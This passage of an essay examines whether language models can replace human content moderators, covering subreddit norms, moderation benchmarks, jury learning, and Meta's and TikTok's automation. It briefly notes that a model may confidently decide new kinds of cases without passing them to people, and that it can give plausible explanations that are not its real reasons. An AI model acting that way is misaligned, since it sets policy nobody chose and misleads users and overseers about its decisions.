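Deciding by precedent depends on knowing which similarities matter. An electric scooter has two wheels like a bicycle and a motor like a motorcycle, and a park keeper has to decide which matters for the rule. Software usually measures similarity by comparing the overall meaning of two texts. Leon, who forgot to heal his teammates, and Martin, who slept through the hospital's call, received the same insult word for word, so a search that compared only the replies would treat either case as a perfect precedent for the other.

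People don't have to decide every borderline case. Written guidelines for human reviewers often explain when to pass a case to someone more senior, and a policy prompt can include the same instruction. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's stated confidence was useful in several settings for choosing which posts to send to a person, though its probabilities were not always accurate. If the policy team then rules on one post, software can apply that ruling to thousands of similar ones. But a model may be confident about a new kind of case and decide it without passing it on. It would then treat all similar posts the same way, under a policy that nobody at the company had chosen.

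## Recognising a community's unwritten norms

Many online communities leave most of their norms unwritten. On Reddit, anyone can start a community, called a subreddit, and volunteers moderate it. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that about half of all subreddits have no explicit rules. Software that moderates one of these subreddits has to work out the norms from what people do there, which is a harder test of the fourth premise than following a policy prompt.

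### Norms at three scales

Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits had removed over ten months from May 2016. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier to predict removals. They then ran all 100 classifiers on every comment to estimate which subreddits would have removed it if someone had posted it there. They grouped the subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree and read samples of the comments to name the norms.

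They found 8 norms that nearly every subreddit enforced, 21 that groups of subreddits shared, and 15 that were specific to single subreddits.

| Who enforces the norm | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|
| Nearly all 100 subreddits | Racist and homophobic abuse; personal attacks; criticism of moderators |
| A group of subreddits | Jokes and personal reactions (a group that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians); comments that only say thank you (a group that includes r/videos) |
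| One subreddit | Theories based on school-level science (r/askscience); arguing with the author of a post (r/CreepyPMs, a support community) |

Most of these norms did not appear in the subreddits' written rules. Someone with a general sense of decency could guess most of the first row but not the second, since few people would guess that a thank-you could be unwelcome.

Shared norms are much easier for software to recognise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) describes classifiers, trained on the same removed comments, that caught 99% of violations of these norms. Because such high recall lowers precision, the researchers paid crowd workers to check a sample of what the classifiers flagged. By contrast, when Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict everything that one subreddit's moderators would remove, it averaged 71%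 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

Their method finds the norms that moderators enforce, which may differ from what members expect of one another. For example, a ban on criticising moderators counts as one of the eight shared norms because moderators nearly everywhere remove such criticism, but the members who post it might call the removals an abuse of power.

People found the local norms hard to recognise too. Three researchers each read 100 sets of about ten similar comments, and for 32 of the sets they could not identify the norm the comments had broken. Some of those sets may have been noise from the classifiers, but the researchers also blamed their lack of background as outsiders. A contractor who has never visited a subreddit would also lack that background.

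### Predicting what a community values

Removed comments show what a community's moderators reject. Goyal and colleagues tested whether models could recognise what the community's members especially like. Their test, VASTU, contains 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits about games, science, advice, politics and general questions. Half of the comments had scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in the top 5% for their subreddit, and the other half were below the 70th percentile. The models had to tell which half each comment belonged to.

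The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the kind of score Sabadin and colleagues used to compare languages. Here, it is the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen comment from the other half, so guessing scores 0.5. Unlike precision and recall, AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

| System | AUROC |
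|---|---|
| Ranking comments by low toxicity | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain prompt | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.58 |
| An older model trained to predict scores across Reddit | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, also given a description of the subreddit and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small LLM with extra training on these subreddits, given the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a small text model, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
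| ModernBERT, trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 |

Ranking by low toxicity did slightly worse than guessing, so politeness doesn't indicate what these communities value. The small trained models beat every prompted LLM. Reasoning didn't help the LLMs. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.58 to 0.56 when the researchers prompted it to think step by step, and GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, did worst of the three prompted LLMs.

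Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that the model often rejected short jokes, casual swearing and references that only regulars would understand, apparently because it treated effort and politeness as signs of quality. It also accepted comments that sounded authoritative but fell short of the standards of expert communities such as r/AskHistorians.

With plain prompts, the LLMs missed over 80% of the valued comments, partly because of how the question was worded. They had to predict whether a comment would be in the top 5%, and a literal reading of that would lead to few yes answers. But half of the comments in the test were in the top 5%.

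The LLMs also answered only "high" or "low", while the trained models gave probabilities. For a system with two possible answers, AUROC is the average of its accuracy on the two halves. A model that approved 20% of the valued comments and 4% of the others would score (0.20 + 0.96) ÷ 2 = 0.58, even though five of every six comments it approved were valued. Such a model approves far too few comments, but it can partly distinguish the ones the community values. If the researchers had asked the LLMs for probabilities, the gap between them and the trained models might have been smaller.

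Goyal and colleagues conclude that platforms need models adapted to each community. Their results support training on a community's votes more clearly than training a separate model for each community, which raised ModernBERT's score by only 0.01. A comment's subject often reveals which community it came from, so the single model trained on all the communities may have learned local tastes anyway. Those tastes did differ. Polite and supportive language was the best predictor of a high score in the advice communities, but it counted slightly against a comment in those about games, science and politics.

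VASTU can't show whether a model can recognise what a community permits. The researchers left out removed comments, and most comments below the 70th percentile were probably acceptable but unremarkable. Upvotes measure popularity, which also depends on how early a comment appears, so no system that uses only the text could get a perfect score. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and much stronger models have since replaced the LLMs tested. The researchers also didn't measure how well people do at the same task.

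Votes contain some evidence about norms. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), three people read high- and low-scoring replies to 50 posts in five health communities on Reddit. They considered why each reply had done well or badly, looking at its language, advice and formatting, and agreed on a list of implicit norms. The scores were useful because the readers could tell unpopular replies from improper ones, which can't be done from the scores alone.

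### Tests of newer models

In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) used more recent data from many more communities, covering 6,919 subreddits and discussions up to September 2025. They gave 17 models a profile of a community, a post, and about four replies, and asked which reply the community preferred. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

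The models did better with actual conversations from the community than with a summary, and better in large communities than in small ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored only 32%. The researchers limited every response to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), which may have cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier.

Models from 2026 have done better, though on invented group chats. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested whether a model could join a chat and pick up an unstated norm. In one kind of group, for example, friends respond to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. The model read the conversation and wrote the next message, and another LLM judged whether it followed the norm.

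With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the norm in 37% of the 38 chats and Claude Fable 5 in 47%. When the prompt mentioned that a local pattern or norm might apply, without saying what it was, these rates rose to 84% and 82%. With the same hint, GPT-5.5 barely changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

A platform could easily put that hint in every prompt, so the higher figures are more relevant. The plain-prompt figures are also low by design, because Winiarek and colleagues discarded chats in which a Gemini model followed the norm without seeing any examples of it. Gemini's high score may be inflated, because the judge was itself a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

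*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) let the conversation continue so that the other participants, also played by LLMs, could object when the model broke a norm. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed course after 84% of objections and Mistral Medium 3.1 after 58%. The models responded to direct criticism more often than to mockery, which they did not always seem to recognise as disapproval. The more examples of a norm Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen beforehand, the less often they tended to break it again after their first mistake. The four open models showed no such tendency.

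These results suggest that the best models can infer an unwritten norm from a short conversation, at least when the prompt tells them to look for one. That is an advance on VASTU, where the models had little or no conversation to learn from. But each chat had one hidden norm that almost everyone followed, and the models only had to behave acceptably themselves. A moderator has to judge other people's messages, in groups with many norms, some of which members disagree about.

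### Whose norm a model learns

When people disagree about a label, developers usually train the model on the majority's answer, which hides the disagreement. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which a toxic-comment classifier's AUROC was a seemingly near-perfect 0.95 against the majority's labels, but fell to 0.73 once the researchers took account of the people who disagreed with the majority.

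A community's vote scores can hide disagreement too. Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so a score of 5 might come from 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or from 100 and 95. Lin and Wei estimated the underlying votes and had models predict how a community's support was divided among the replies to a post. This was harder for the models than choosing the community's favourite reply. The best model ordered roughly 58% of reply pairs correctly.

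Gordon and colleagues propose choosing openly whose opinions count. They train a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The person in charge then decides the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The software picks annotators who fit that description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median result, so that one unusual jury doesn't determine the outcome.

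Suppose the bereavement group has 200 members, 20 of whom lost their partners within the past year. A long-standing member posts a dark joke about her husband's ashes. On a scale from 0 (fine) to 4 (completely unacceptable), the model predicts that recently bereaved members would give the joke 3.2 on average and everyone else would give it 1.2. The group removes a post if the average rating of a 12-person jury is above 2.

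| How the group chooses the jury | Recently bereaved jurors | Other jurors | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to membership | 1 | 11 | 1.37 | Leave up |
| Equal numbers of each | 6 | 6 | 2.20 | Remove |
| Equal numbers, then two seats changed | 4 | 8 | 1.87 | Leave up |

The predictions are the same for all three juries, and only the allocation of seats changes the verdict. Someone who thinks every member should count equally would choose the first jury, while someone who thinks the group exists mainly for people in the worst months of grief might choose the second. The third is what Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury, one changed just enough to reverse the original decision. It could show the author how close her case was.

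In the main experiment, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries to judge toxic comments. Compared with the juries implied by a large existing dataset, theirs had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using the new juries' ratings changed 14% of the system's verdicts.

People could rig a jury by choosing who sits on it, and this is a serious worry. A founder who hated dark jokes could keep adding recently bereaved jurors until the software gave the result she wanted, and she could use counterfactual juries to work out how many she needed. She would have less room to do this if the group had to settle the jury before it saw any cases. But majority voting isn't neutral either. In this group, the 20 people most likely to be hurt by a joke will always lose when the other 180 enjoy it.

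A predicted juror is also a poor substitute for a real one in some ways. The model's predictions of individual ratings were still off by 0.62 points on average, though a standard model that predicts one rating for everybody was off by 1.05. Predicted jurors can't ask the author what she meant, or change their minds after hearing from each other, as real jurors could. Jury learning requires sensitive information about the annotators, such as which of them are recently bereaved.

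Disagreement also makes it hard to say how good a model is. For *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), three people sorted subreddit rules into 12 types, such as rules about harassment. This should be much easier than judging a joke about ashes, but their agreement was only about 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority's label only 67% of the time, but its agreement with the majority was 0.62 on the same scale, nearly as high as the people's agreement with one another.

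### Would more local examples be enough?

There is good evidence that local examples help. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev, the model that returns a choice without generating text, the five most similar past decisions from the same subreddit. In six subreddits with long records, its accuracy at choosing which rule a comment broke, if any, rose from 53% to 65%. On a test covering many more subreddits, it rose from 48% to 54%. (Always answering "no rule broken" would get 50%.) GPT-5.2 reached 58% on the wider test when given the surrounding discussion but no past decisions. The experiment used written rules, but past decisions show how moderators interpret them, and that interpretation is often unwritten.

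Someone who favours automation could add that platforms have barely begun to use their records. The LLMs in VASTU were given at most three labelled examples from a community, while a large subreddit has many thousands. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that a new community could adopt the widely shared norms as defaults and borrow data from communities with similar values. If the newest models can pick up a norm from one conversation, they might learn the rest from a few weeks of discussion.

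Adding examples helps less after a norm changes, because most of the available examples reflect the old norm. Suppose the gaming forum has 1,000 past decisions about insults to beginners, 900 of them from before its members turned against such insults. If the software retrieves five of these decisions at random, the chance that at least three reflect the new norm is under 1%.

The forum could set the software to give recent decisions more weight, but the software would then have fewer decisions to learn from. If moderators removed three such insults last week, the members may have changed their minds, or a new moderator may dislike swearing. A regular could find out which by asking around, but the software would need evidence of what members thought of the removals.

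Extra examples also don't show which features of a comment matter. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, models copied harmless habits along with the real rule. One version of the added component compared messages the group had accepted with messages it had rejected, which should have helped separate the habits from the rule, but it reduced the copying only somewhat. Wynn and colleagues suggest that a model needs to work out whether the group would still have objected if one feature of the message had been different. Ordinary moderation records seldom show this, because members don't post the same comment twice with one detail changed.

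Better models may become good at this kind of inference, and the improvement from VASTU to LoSoNA is a reason to expect some progress. That progress would not cover norms that nobody has broken yet, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues call "passive norms" and say their classifiers may miss. A model with broad knowledge of how people behave could guess many of them, such as the norm against joking about funeral costs in a bereavement group.

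If some widowed people started a group to laugh about death, a model using defaults from other bereavement groups would probably remove the jokes they wanted to share. The founder could fix this with one sentence of instructions, because she already knows what the group is for. A month later, members might find that they can laugh about their own funerals but not a child's, and someone would have to notice this and add it to the instructions.

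## What happened when companies replaced human reviewers

Since 2025, Meta and TikTok have handed much of their reviewers' work to software. This has provided evidence of how models perform on live platforms, where scammers adapt to them and people lose accounts because of moderation errors. Tests on stored posts can't measure these effects. Most of the figures come from the companies, while most complaints come from people who have lost a job or an account.

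### Why companies want fewer reviewers

No company could pay people to review everything posted on a large platform. People posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, or about two million a day, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Meta did not have people review everything before it had LLMs, and Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reports that the company declined to say how many user reports no person ever reviewed. Without an LLM, many posts would still not have been reviewed carefully by a person.

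Companies have two reasons to automate review: a scam or a threat can do harm while it waits in a queue, and automation can cut costs. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that automating review could save Meta billions of dollars a year, and its sources said the main aim was to help pay for the company's AI spending. Meta denies this and says the aim is better decisions, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) suggests that replacing its own staff would also make it easier for Meta to sell AI as a substitute for staff.

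The work also harms the people who do it. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators see child sexual exploitation, rape, terrorism, self-harm and cruelty to animals. Former moderators have sued Facebook over post-traumatic stress disorder. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the co-chairs of the Oversight Board count sparing reviewers from such material among the main possible benefits of Meta's plans.

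This seems to me the best reason for automation, because it holds even if the software is slightly worse than people.

A company might reasonably accept a few more errors on videos of child abuse if nobody had to watch them all day. But sparing reviewers from trauma justifies automating only part of the job, since deciding whether a joke about a football club is racist is less likely to traumatise anyone. People still have to look at some of the worst material to label training data and check the software, and if software handles the mild cases, the remaining reviewers may see little else. Shorter shifts and better psychological care would help them whether or not the company automates.

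### Meta's move to language models

In January 2025, Meta promised more speech and fewer mistakes. It dropped its outside fact-checkers and much of its proactive moderation, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. In its report on the first quarter of that year, Meta said that LLMs surpassed human moderators in selected policy areas. According to the business site TechRound, the models were also taking posts out of review queues when they classified them as harmless with high confidence. In December 2025, Meta reported a test in which LLMs were better than both its existing software and its reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

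In March 2026, Meta turned these trials into a general plan, announcing that it would rely less on the outside vendors that employ most of its reviewers. Accenture has been one of those vendors, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta did not say how many of its thousands of contract reviewers would lose their jobs. That spring it also cut about 8,000 of its own jobs, 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Only some of the employees affected worked on moderation.

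The Financial Times reported in June that LLMs had taken over about half of the requests that Meta would otherwise have sent to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Outlets that repeated the story disagree about when LLMs reached the 50% share. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) ("Meta reportedly replaces human reviewers with AI; large models have taken over 50% of requests") puts it in 2026, and Social Media Today gives 50% as the current share. The later date is more likely, because Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, published in March 2026, that it was only beginning to deploy its more advanced systems.

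Social Media Today's headline also presents the 90% as a share of staff, which is a different quantity. Suppose older software handles 800 of every 1,000 flagged posts and people review the other 200. If an LLM takes half of those 200, people still decide 100 posts, or 10% of the total. If the LLM takes the easy posts, which need 20 seconds each, and leaves those that need three minutes, it halves the number of posts people review but cuts their reviewing time by only a tenth.

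According to The Decoder, Meta trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers. The company had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two equally accurate models can disagree about many posts, so a switch like this can change the outcome for some authors even if the rules stay the same.

Employees told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast, that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that the company had too few measures of how well the models worked. Meta rejected the criticism. In November, employees gave the Guardian a similar account. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that colleagues who could once fix mistakes are gone. One employee repeatedly tried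 to contact certain teams and found they no longer existed.

Summaries of the Guardian's article differ on the size of the cuts. Dupré writes that some teams were cut to two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that they lost half or two-thirds. Either way, some of the trouble may come from having too few people rather than from the models. Employees whose jobs are at risk also have a reason to think badly of the replacement, and Meta has a reason to think well of it.

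### How 9% and 0.1% can both be true

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. About 9 in every 100 removals on Facebook were therefore mistakes. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts in late 2025, but that figure is a share of everything posted, not of removals.

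The two figures use different denominators. Meta removes slightly under 1% of posts, so suppose it removes 1,000 out of 100,000. At 91% precision, 90 of those removals are mistakes, which is 9% of removals but 0.09% of posts. If users published another 100,000 harmless posts and Meta removed none of them, the share of posts removed by mistake would halve, though the number of mistakes would stay the same. Even 0.1% of 200 billion posts is 200 million.

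Neither figure counts the violations that Meta missed. The table shows two hypothetical platforms that make the same 1,000 removals among 100,000 posts.

| | 1,300 posts break the rules | 4,550 posts break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals | 910 | 910 |
| Wrongful removals | 90 | 90 |
| Violations missed | 390 | 3,640 |
| Precision | 91% | 91% |
| Wrongful removals as a share of all posts | 0.09% | 0.09% |
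| Recall | 70% | 20% |

By Meta's two measures, the platforms are equally good, but one catches most of the violations and the other leaves four-fifths of them up.

A single precision figure can also hide large differences between rules. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 removals are for nudity, 36 of them mistaken, and 100 are for harassment, 54 of them mistaken. Overall precision is still 91%, although more than half of the harassment removals are wrong. An average over time can likewise hide a short spike in errors. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period. Human reviewers also make many mistakes, but a single fault is unlikely to double their error rate all at once.

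Still, these figures don't show a collapse. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so it seems to have stayed about the same on one platform and improved on the other while LLMs took over reviews. Critics who think moderation has become much worse need to explain this, perhaps by pointing to particular languages or rules, or to missed violations.

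### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

Meta's main evidence that LLMs are better than human reviewers is that, on average in its tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes when enforcing the rules and found 10% more violations. If that is right, it is a real improvement. A company can usually make fewer mistakes by removing less, or catch more violations by removing more, but these models seem to do both.

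The average of 13% fewer errors is hard to interpret without knowing how often the reviewers were wrong. If reviewers get 2% of decisions wrong, the models get 1.74% wrong. If reviewers get 30% wrong, the models get about 26% wrong, and both rates are too high. The average of 10% more violations found also depends on the starting point, since it could mean going from 80 in every 100 to 88, or from 20 to 22.

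A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors, either. If people make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the models would make 87. Because the models are cheaper, the company might have them decide 1,200 cases, and they would make about 104 mistakes.

Averages may also explain how Meta and its employees can both be right. Here is a hypothetical test of 1,000 decisions.

| | Decisions | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by LLMs |
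|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in English | 850 | 100 | 70 |
| Posts in other languages | 150 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 | 100 |

The LLMs make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall, but twice as many in languages other than English. Employees who handle complaints in those languages would see moderation get much worse. Meta could settle whether moderation has improved by publishing its results for each language and rule, and Aswad and colleagues have urged it to publish its test results.

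### Who decides what counts as a mistake

To show that an LLM makes fewer mistakes than reviewers, Meta needs a correct answer for each post, and that answer can't come from the LLM or the reviewers. In its public statements about the 13%, Meta doesn't explain who supplied those answers. If senior staff did, by applying internal guidance, a "mistake" is a departure from that guidance, and a test can't reveal that the guidance is wrong. Staff can also miss the same things as reviewers. For example, Meta's reviewers left up both monkey-emoji posts, and it took the Oversight Board to establish that this was an error.

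The same question affects prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. Prevalence reflects missed violations better than precision does, because Meta labels a sample of content instead of looking only at what it removed. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to LLMs that closed gaps in enforcement. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events.

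These estimates depend heavily on the reviewers who label the samples. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta said the increase was only apparent, because it had changed how it trained those reviewers. The retraining therefore raised the figure by about half, a larger change than the improvement Meta later credited to LLMs on Facebook.

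In March 2026, Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The first of those reports showed the fall in nudity. The fall may be entirely real, but Meta's summary doesn't separate the effect of better enforcement from any effect of the new method.

An AI model that measures violations can label far more posts than people can, in more languages and without getting tired. But it may miss the same violations as the model that removes them. Suppose that out of 100,000 views, 200 are of openly racist posts and 100 are of posts that use a new code word. The enforcement model prevents 150 of the open ones and none of the coded ones, so true prevalence halves, from about 0.30% to 0.15%. A measuring model that doesn't recognize the code word would report a fall from 0.20% to 0.05%. The reported results would look even better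 if both models missed more violations.

Measuring with a different model would help only if that model had different gaps in its knowledge. A better safeguard would be to have people from the relevant communities regularly label some of the same posts, and to publish how often they disagree with the model. The company would still have to pay for some human review, but labeling a sample of a few thousand posts is much cheaper than reviewing millions.

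In an October statement on elections, the Oversight Board's co-chairs complain that Meta reports how much it does, such as how many accounts it removes, but publishes no measures that transparently evaluate how well its enforcement works (Oversight Board, 2026). The Board had asked for such measures after Brazil's 2022 election.

### Closed accounts and missed threats

Meta defines precision by the pieces of content it removes, so the figure doesn't measure how often it wrongly closes an account. People whose accounts are closed can lose years of posts, a circle of friends and an income.

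Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, summarises several cases from a New York Times investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception, and rejected her appeal a week later. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

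More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta said its older tools, not the new ones, had closed all five accounts that the newspaper asked about. If so, the cases are poor evidence against LLMs, but they are still evidence of what happens when a company automates moderation and removes the people who might have noticed that a teacher or a community organiser was unlikely to be a criminal.

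Automated support can create new problems. In the spring of 2026, people broke into Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support system to send verification codes to a different email address. Social Media Today reports that about 20,000 accounts were affected, while Constantin reports 34,000. Meta says it has fixed the fault.

Some errors have affected prominent political accounts. Before the 2026 elections, Meta removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports that Meta blamed technical glitches while critics alleged suppression. The Oversight Board's co-chairs said that systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the No Kings error and that expert reviewers should have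 handled the Lula case. Neither case shows that an LLM was at fault. Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, though its count also depends on how many people know to contact it.

In June 2026, the Oversight Board considered a permanent account ban for the first time. The case, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban him. It mainly criticized Meta for not reviewing the threats promptly and for acting only after the journalist complained to employees she knew; someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

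Missed threats of this kind don't lower precision. They also weaken the case for the old system, because human reviewers were available in 2025 but the threats didn't reach the right ones in time. Software that spotted a bullseye on a face and sent the post straight to an expert would have helped the journalist more than a larger staff working through a badly ordered queue.

The Board also received more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who said Meta had closed their accounts for reasons that were unclear or wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments can't be used to estimate how often Meta makes mistakes. The Board wants companies to tell users what part automation played in a penalty and to publish meaningful data on account bans. It made no formal recommendations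 because it treated the case as a pilot (Engadget, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, 2026).

Humans still review some accounts, and their decisions can be difficult too. Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes a second case, which the Board announced on 2 December. An Instagram account had a racial slur in its name and a profile picture showing leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, but it had posted nothing else. A human reviewer found that the picture broke Meta's rules, and Meta closed the account. An LLM might well recognise these men more reliably than a contractor would, but it is harder to judge whether a profile picture shows what an account is for. Meta found such judgements difficult enough to refer the case to the Board.

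### TikTok's moderators in London

In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London as it moved towards AI-first moderation. Some of the dismissed workers are fighting the decision. According to Elton, TikTok says automated technology already makes more than 97% of its removals, while Ouazar argues that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses.

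The 97% figure doesn't disprove her claim. The remaining 3% of 188 million removals is over five million videos in three months, or about 60,000 a day. If these are the videos the software couldn't identify, they may be harder to judge than the rest, and some may be worse. The figure also counts only removals, so it excludes videos that moderators watched and rightly left up.

This also does not show that TikTok needs all of its London moderators. The company could be sending them many videos that better software would handle correctly. To find out, it could have moderators and the new software judge the same random sample of these videos, then have a third group check the cases where they differed. A drop in removals by humans would not be enough evidence, because the software might be catching more or fewer people might be looking.

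### Scams and satire

Meta's strongest results come from a few areas, and its employees' complaints from others.

| Kind of work | What people report | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | Meta's new systems stop 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught | Web addresses, prices and logins provide clues |
| Impersonation | User reports of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% | The software can compare a fake account with the real one |
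| Sexual solicitation | The systems catch twice as much as reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes | The rule is fairly clear and past examples are plentiful |
| Sarcasm, humour and coded language | Aswad and colleagues say AI systems still struggle | The meaning depends on intent and shared knowledge |
| Languages other than English | Employees say the systems miss nuance and remove acceptable posts | Training data is scarcer and local meanings change |

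In the first two areas, software can have better information than a reviewer. Meta describes a case in which someone logged into an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. A reviewer who saw only one of these changes would probably find nothing wrong, but the software detected the combination as a takeover. The platform's records contained the necessary context, as the third premise requires, but there is no similar record of whether a Brazilian teenager's joke about a footballer was meant kindly.

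Reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell, but ordinary people may not be any safer from impersonation. Views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by a useful but modest 7% when Meta tested its detection of fake shopping sites more broadly.

The 13% average includes some very large improvements, such as the one for sexual solicitation, so the models could be no better than the people they replace in many other areas, and worse in some. Suppose that solicitation accounts for a fifth of reviewers' mistakes and that the models cut those by 60%. Total mistakes would fall by 12%, and the models would need to cut the other four-fifths by only slightly more than 1% to reach 13%. Meta's two figures may come from different tests, however, and solicitation may account for a much smaller share of mistakes.

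## Accountability, appeals and rule-making without human judges

The fifth premise of the replacement claim is that if software matched the verdicts of a platform's best reviewers on every post this year, the platform could dismiss those reviewers without losing anything else of value. Critics think it would lose people who can answer for decisions, users' acceptance of the process, and a way to discover bad rules.

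### Someone to answer for a decision

The software removes post B, which mocks a schoolteacher, and the man who posted it wants to know why. According to the argument from answerability, a platform that silences him owes him reasons and someone who takes responsibility for them, and software can't take responsibility for anything. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) conclude on similar grounds that LLMs should only assist people's decisions or supplement their deliberation.

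Human moderation seldom met this standard. *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) cites estimates that ordinary reviewers spend 10 to 30 seconds on each item, which leaves no time to write reasons. An LLM can explain every decision and answer follow-up questions. Willner, one of CoPE's developers, sees such explanations to users as a benefit of LLMs beyond accuracy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*.

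An explanation is less useful if it doesn't give the real reason for the decision. Huang cites research in which LLMs could not always understand a post's context, but wrote good explanations once a person had told them the verdict. Huang sees this as a way to save experts' time, and it may be. But a model that can justify a verdict it didn't reach could also justify its own verdicts, whatever caused them. For example, it could plausibly defend removing post B by saying that the post humiliates a private person, or defend leaving it up by saying that the teacher was taking part in public business.

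A platform could test whether its software's explanations are accurate. Suppose the stated reason for removing 100 posts is that they named a private person. Engineers could delete the names and run the posts through the software again. If it still removed 95 of them, the names had rarely affected the decision. A human reviewer is much harder to test this way because she would remember the first version. She may also have come up with her stated reasons after making the decision. In this respect, software could be easier to hold accountable than people.

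A judge's published reasons may not describe her thinking either, but lawyers can hold the court to them in the next case. If the author of post B deletes the teacher's name, reposts and loses the post again, he needs to be able to point out the contradiction to someone.

The person who answers for a moderation decision need not be the one who made it. An airline answers for its autopilot, and a company can answer for its moderation software, just as it answered for contractors who never dealt with users. But the company can do this only if somebody inside it has the authority to reverse a decision and the time to understand it. When hackers took over Athenia Rodney's accounts and Meta closed them, Meta was responsible throughout, but she made no progress until a newspaper intervened. Accountability is a strong reason to have people available when someone objects, but a weak reason to have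 a person read every post first.

### Whether people accept the process

According to the argument from legitimacy, platforms have power over speech but were not elected, so they need users to accept their decisions. Users supposedly accept decisions more readily from people than from software.

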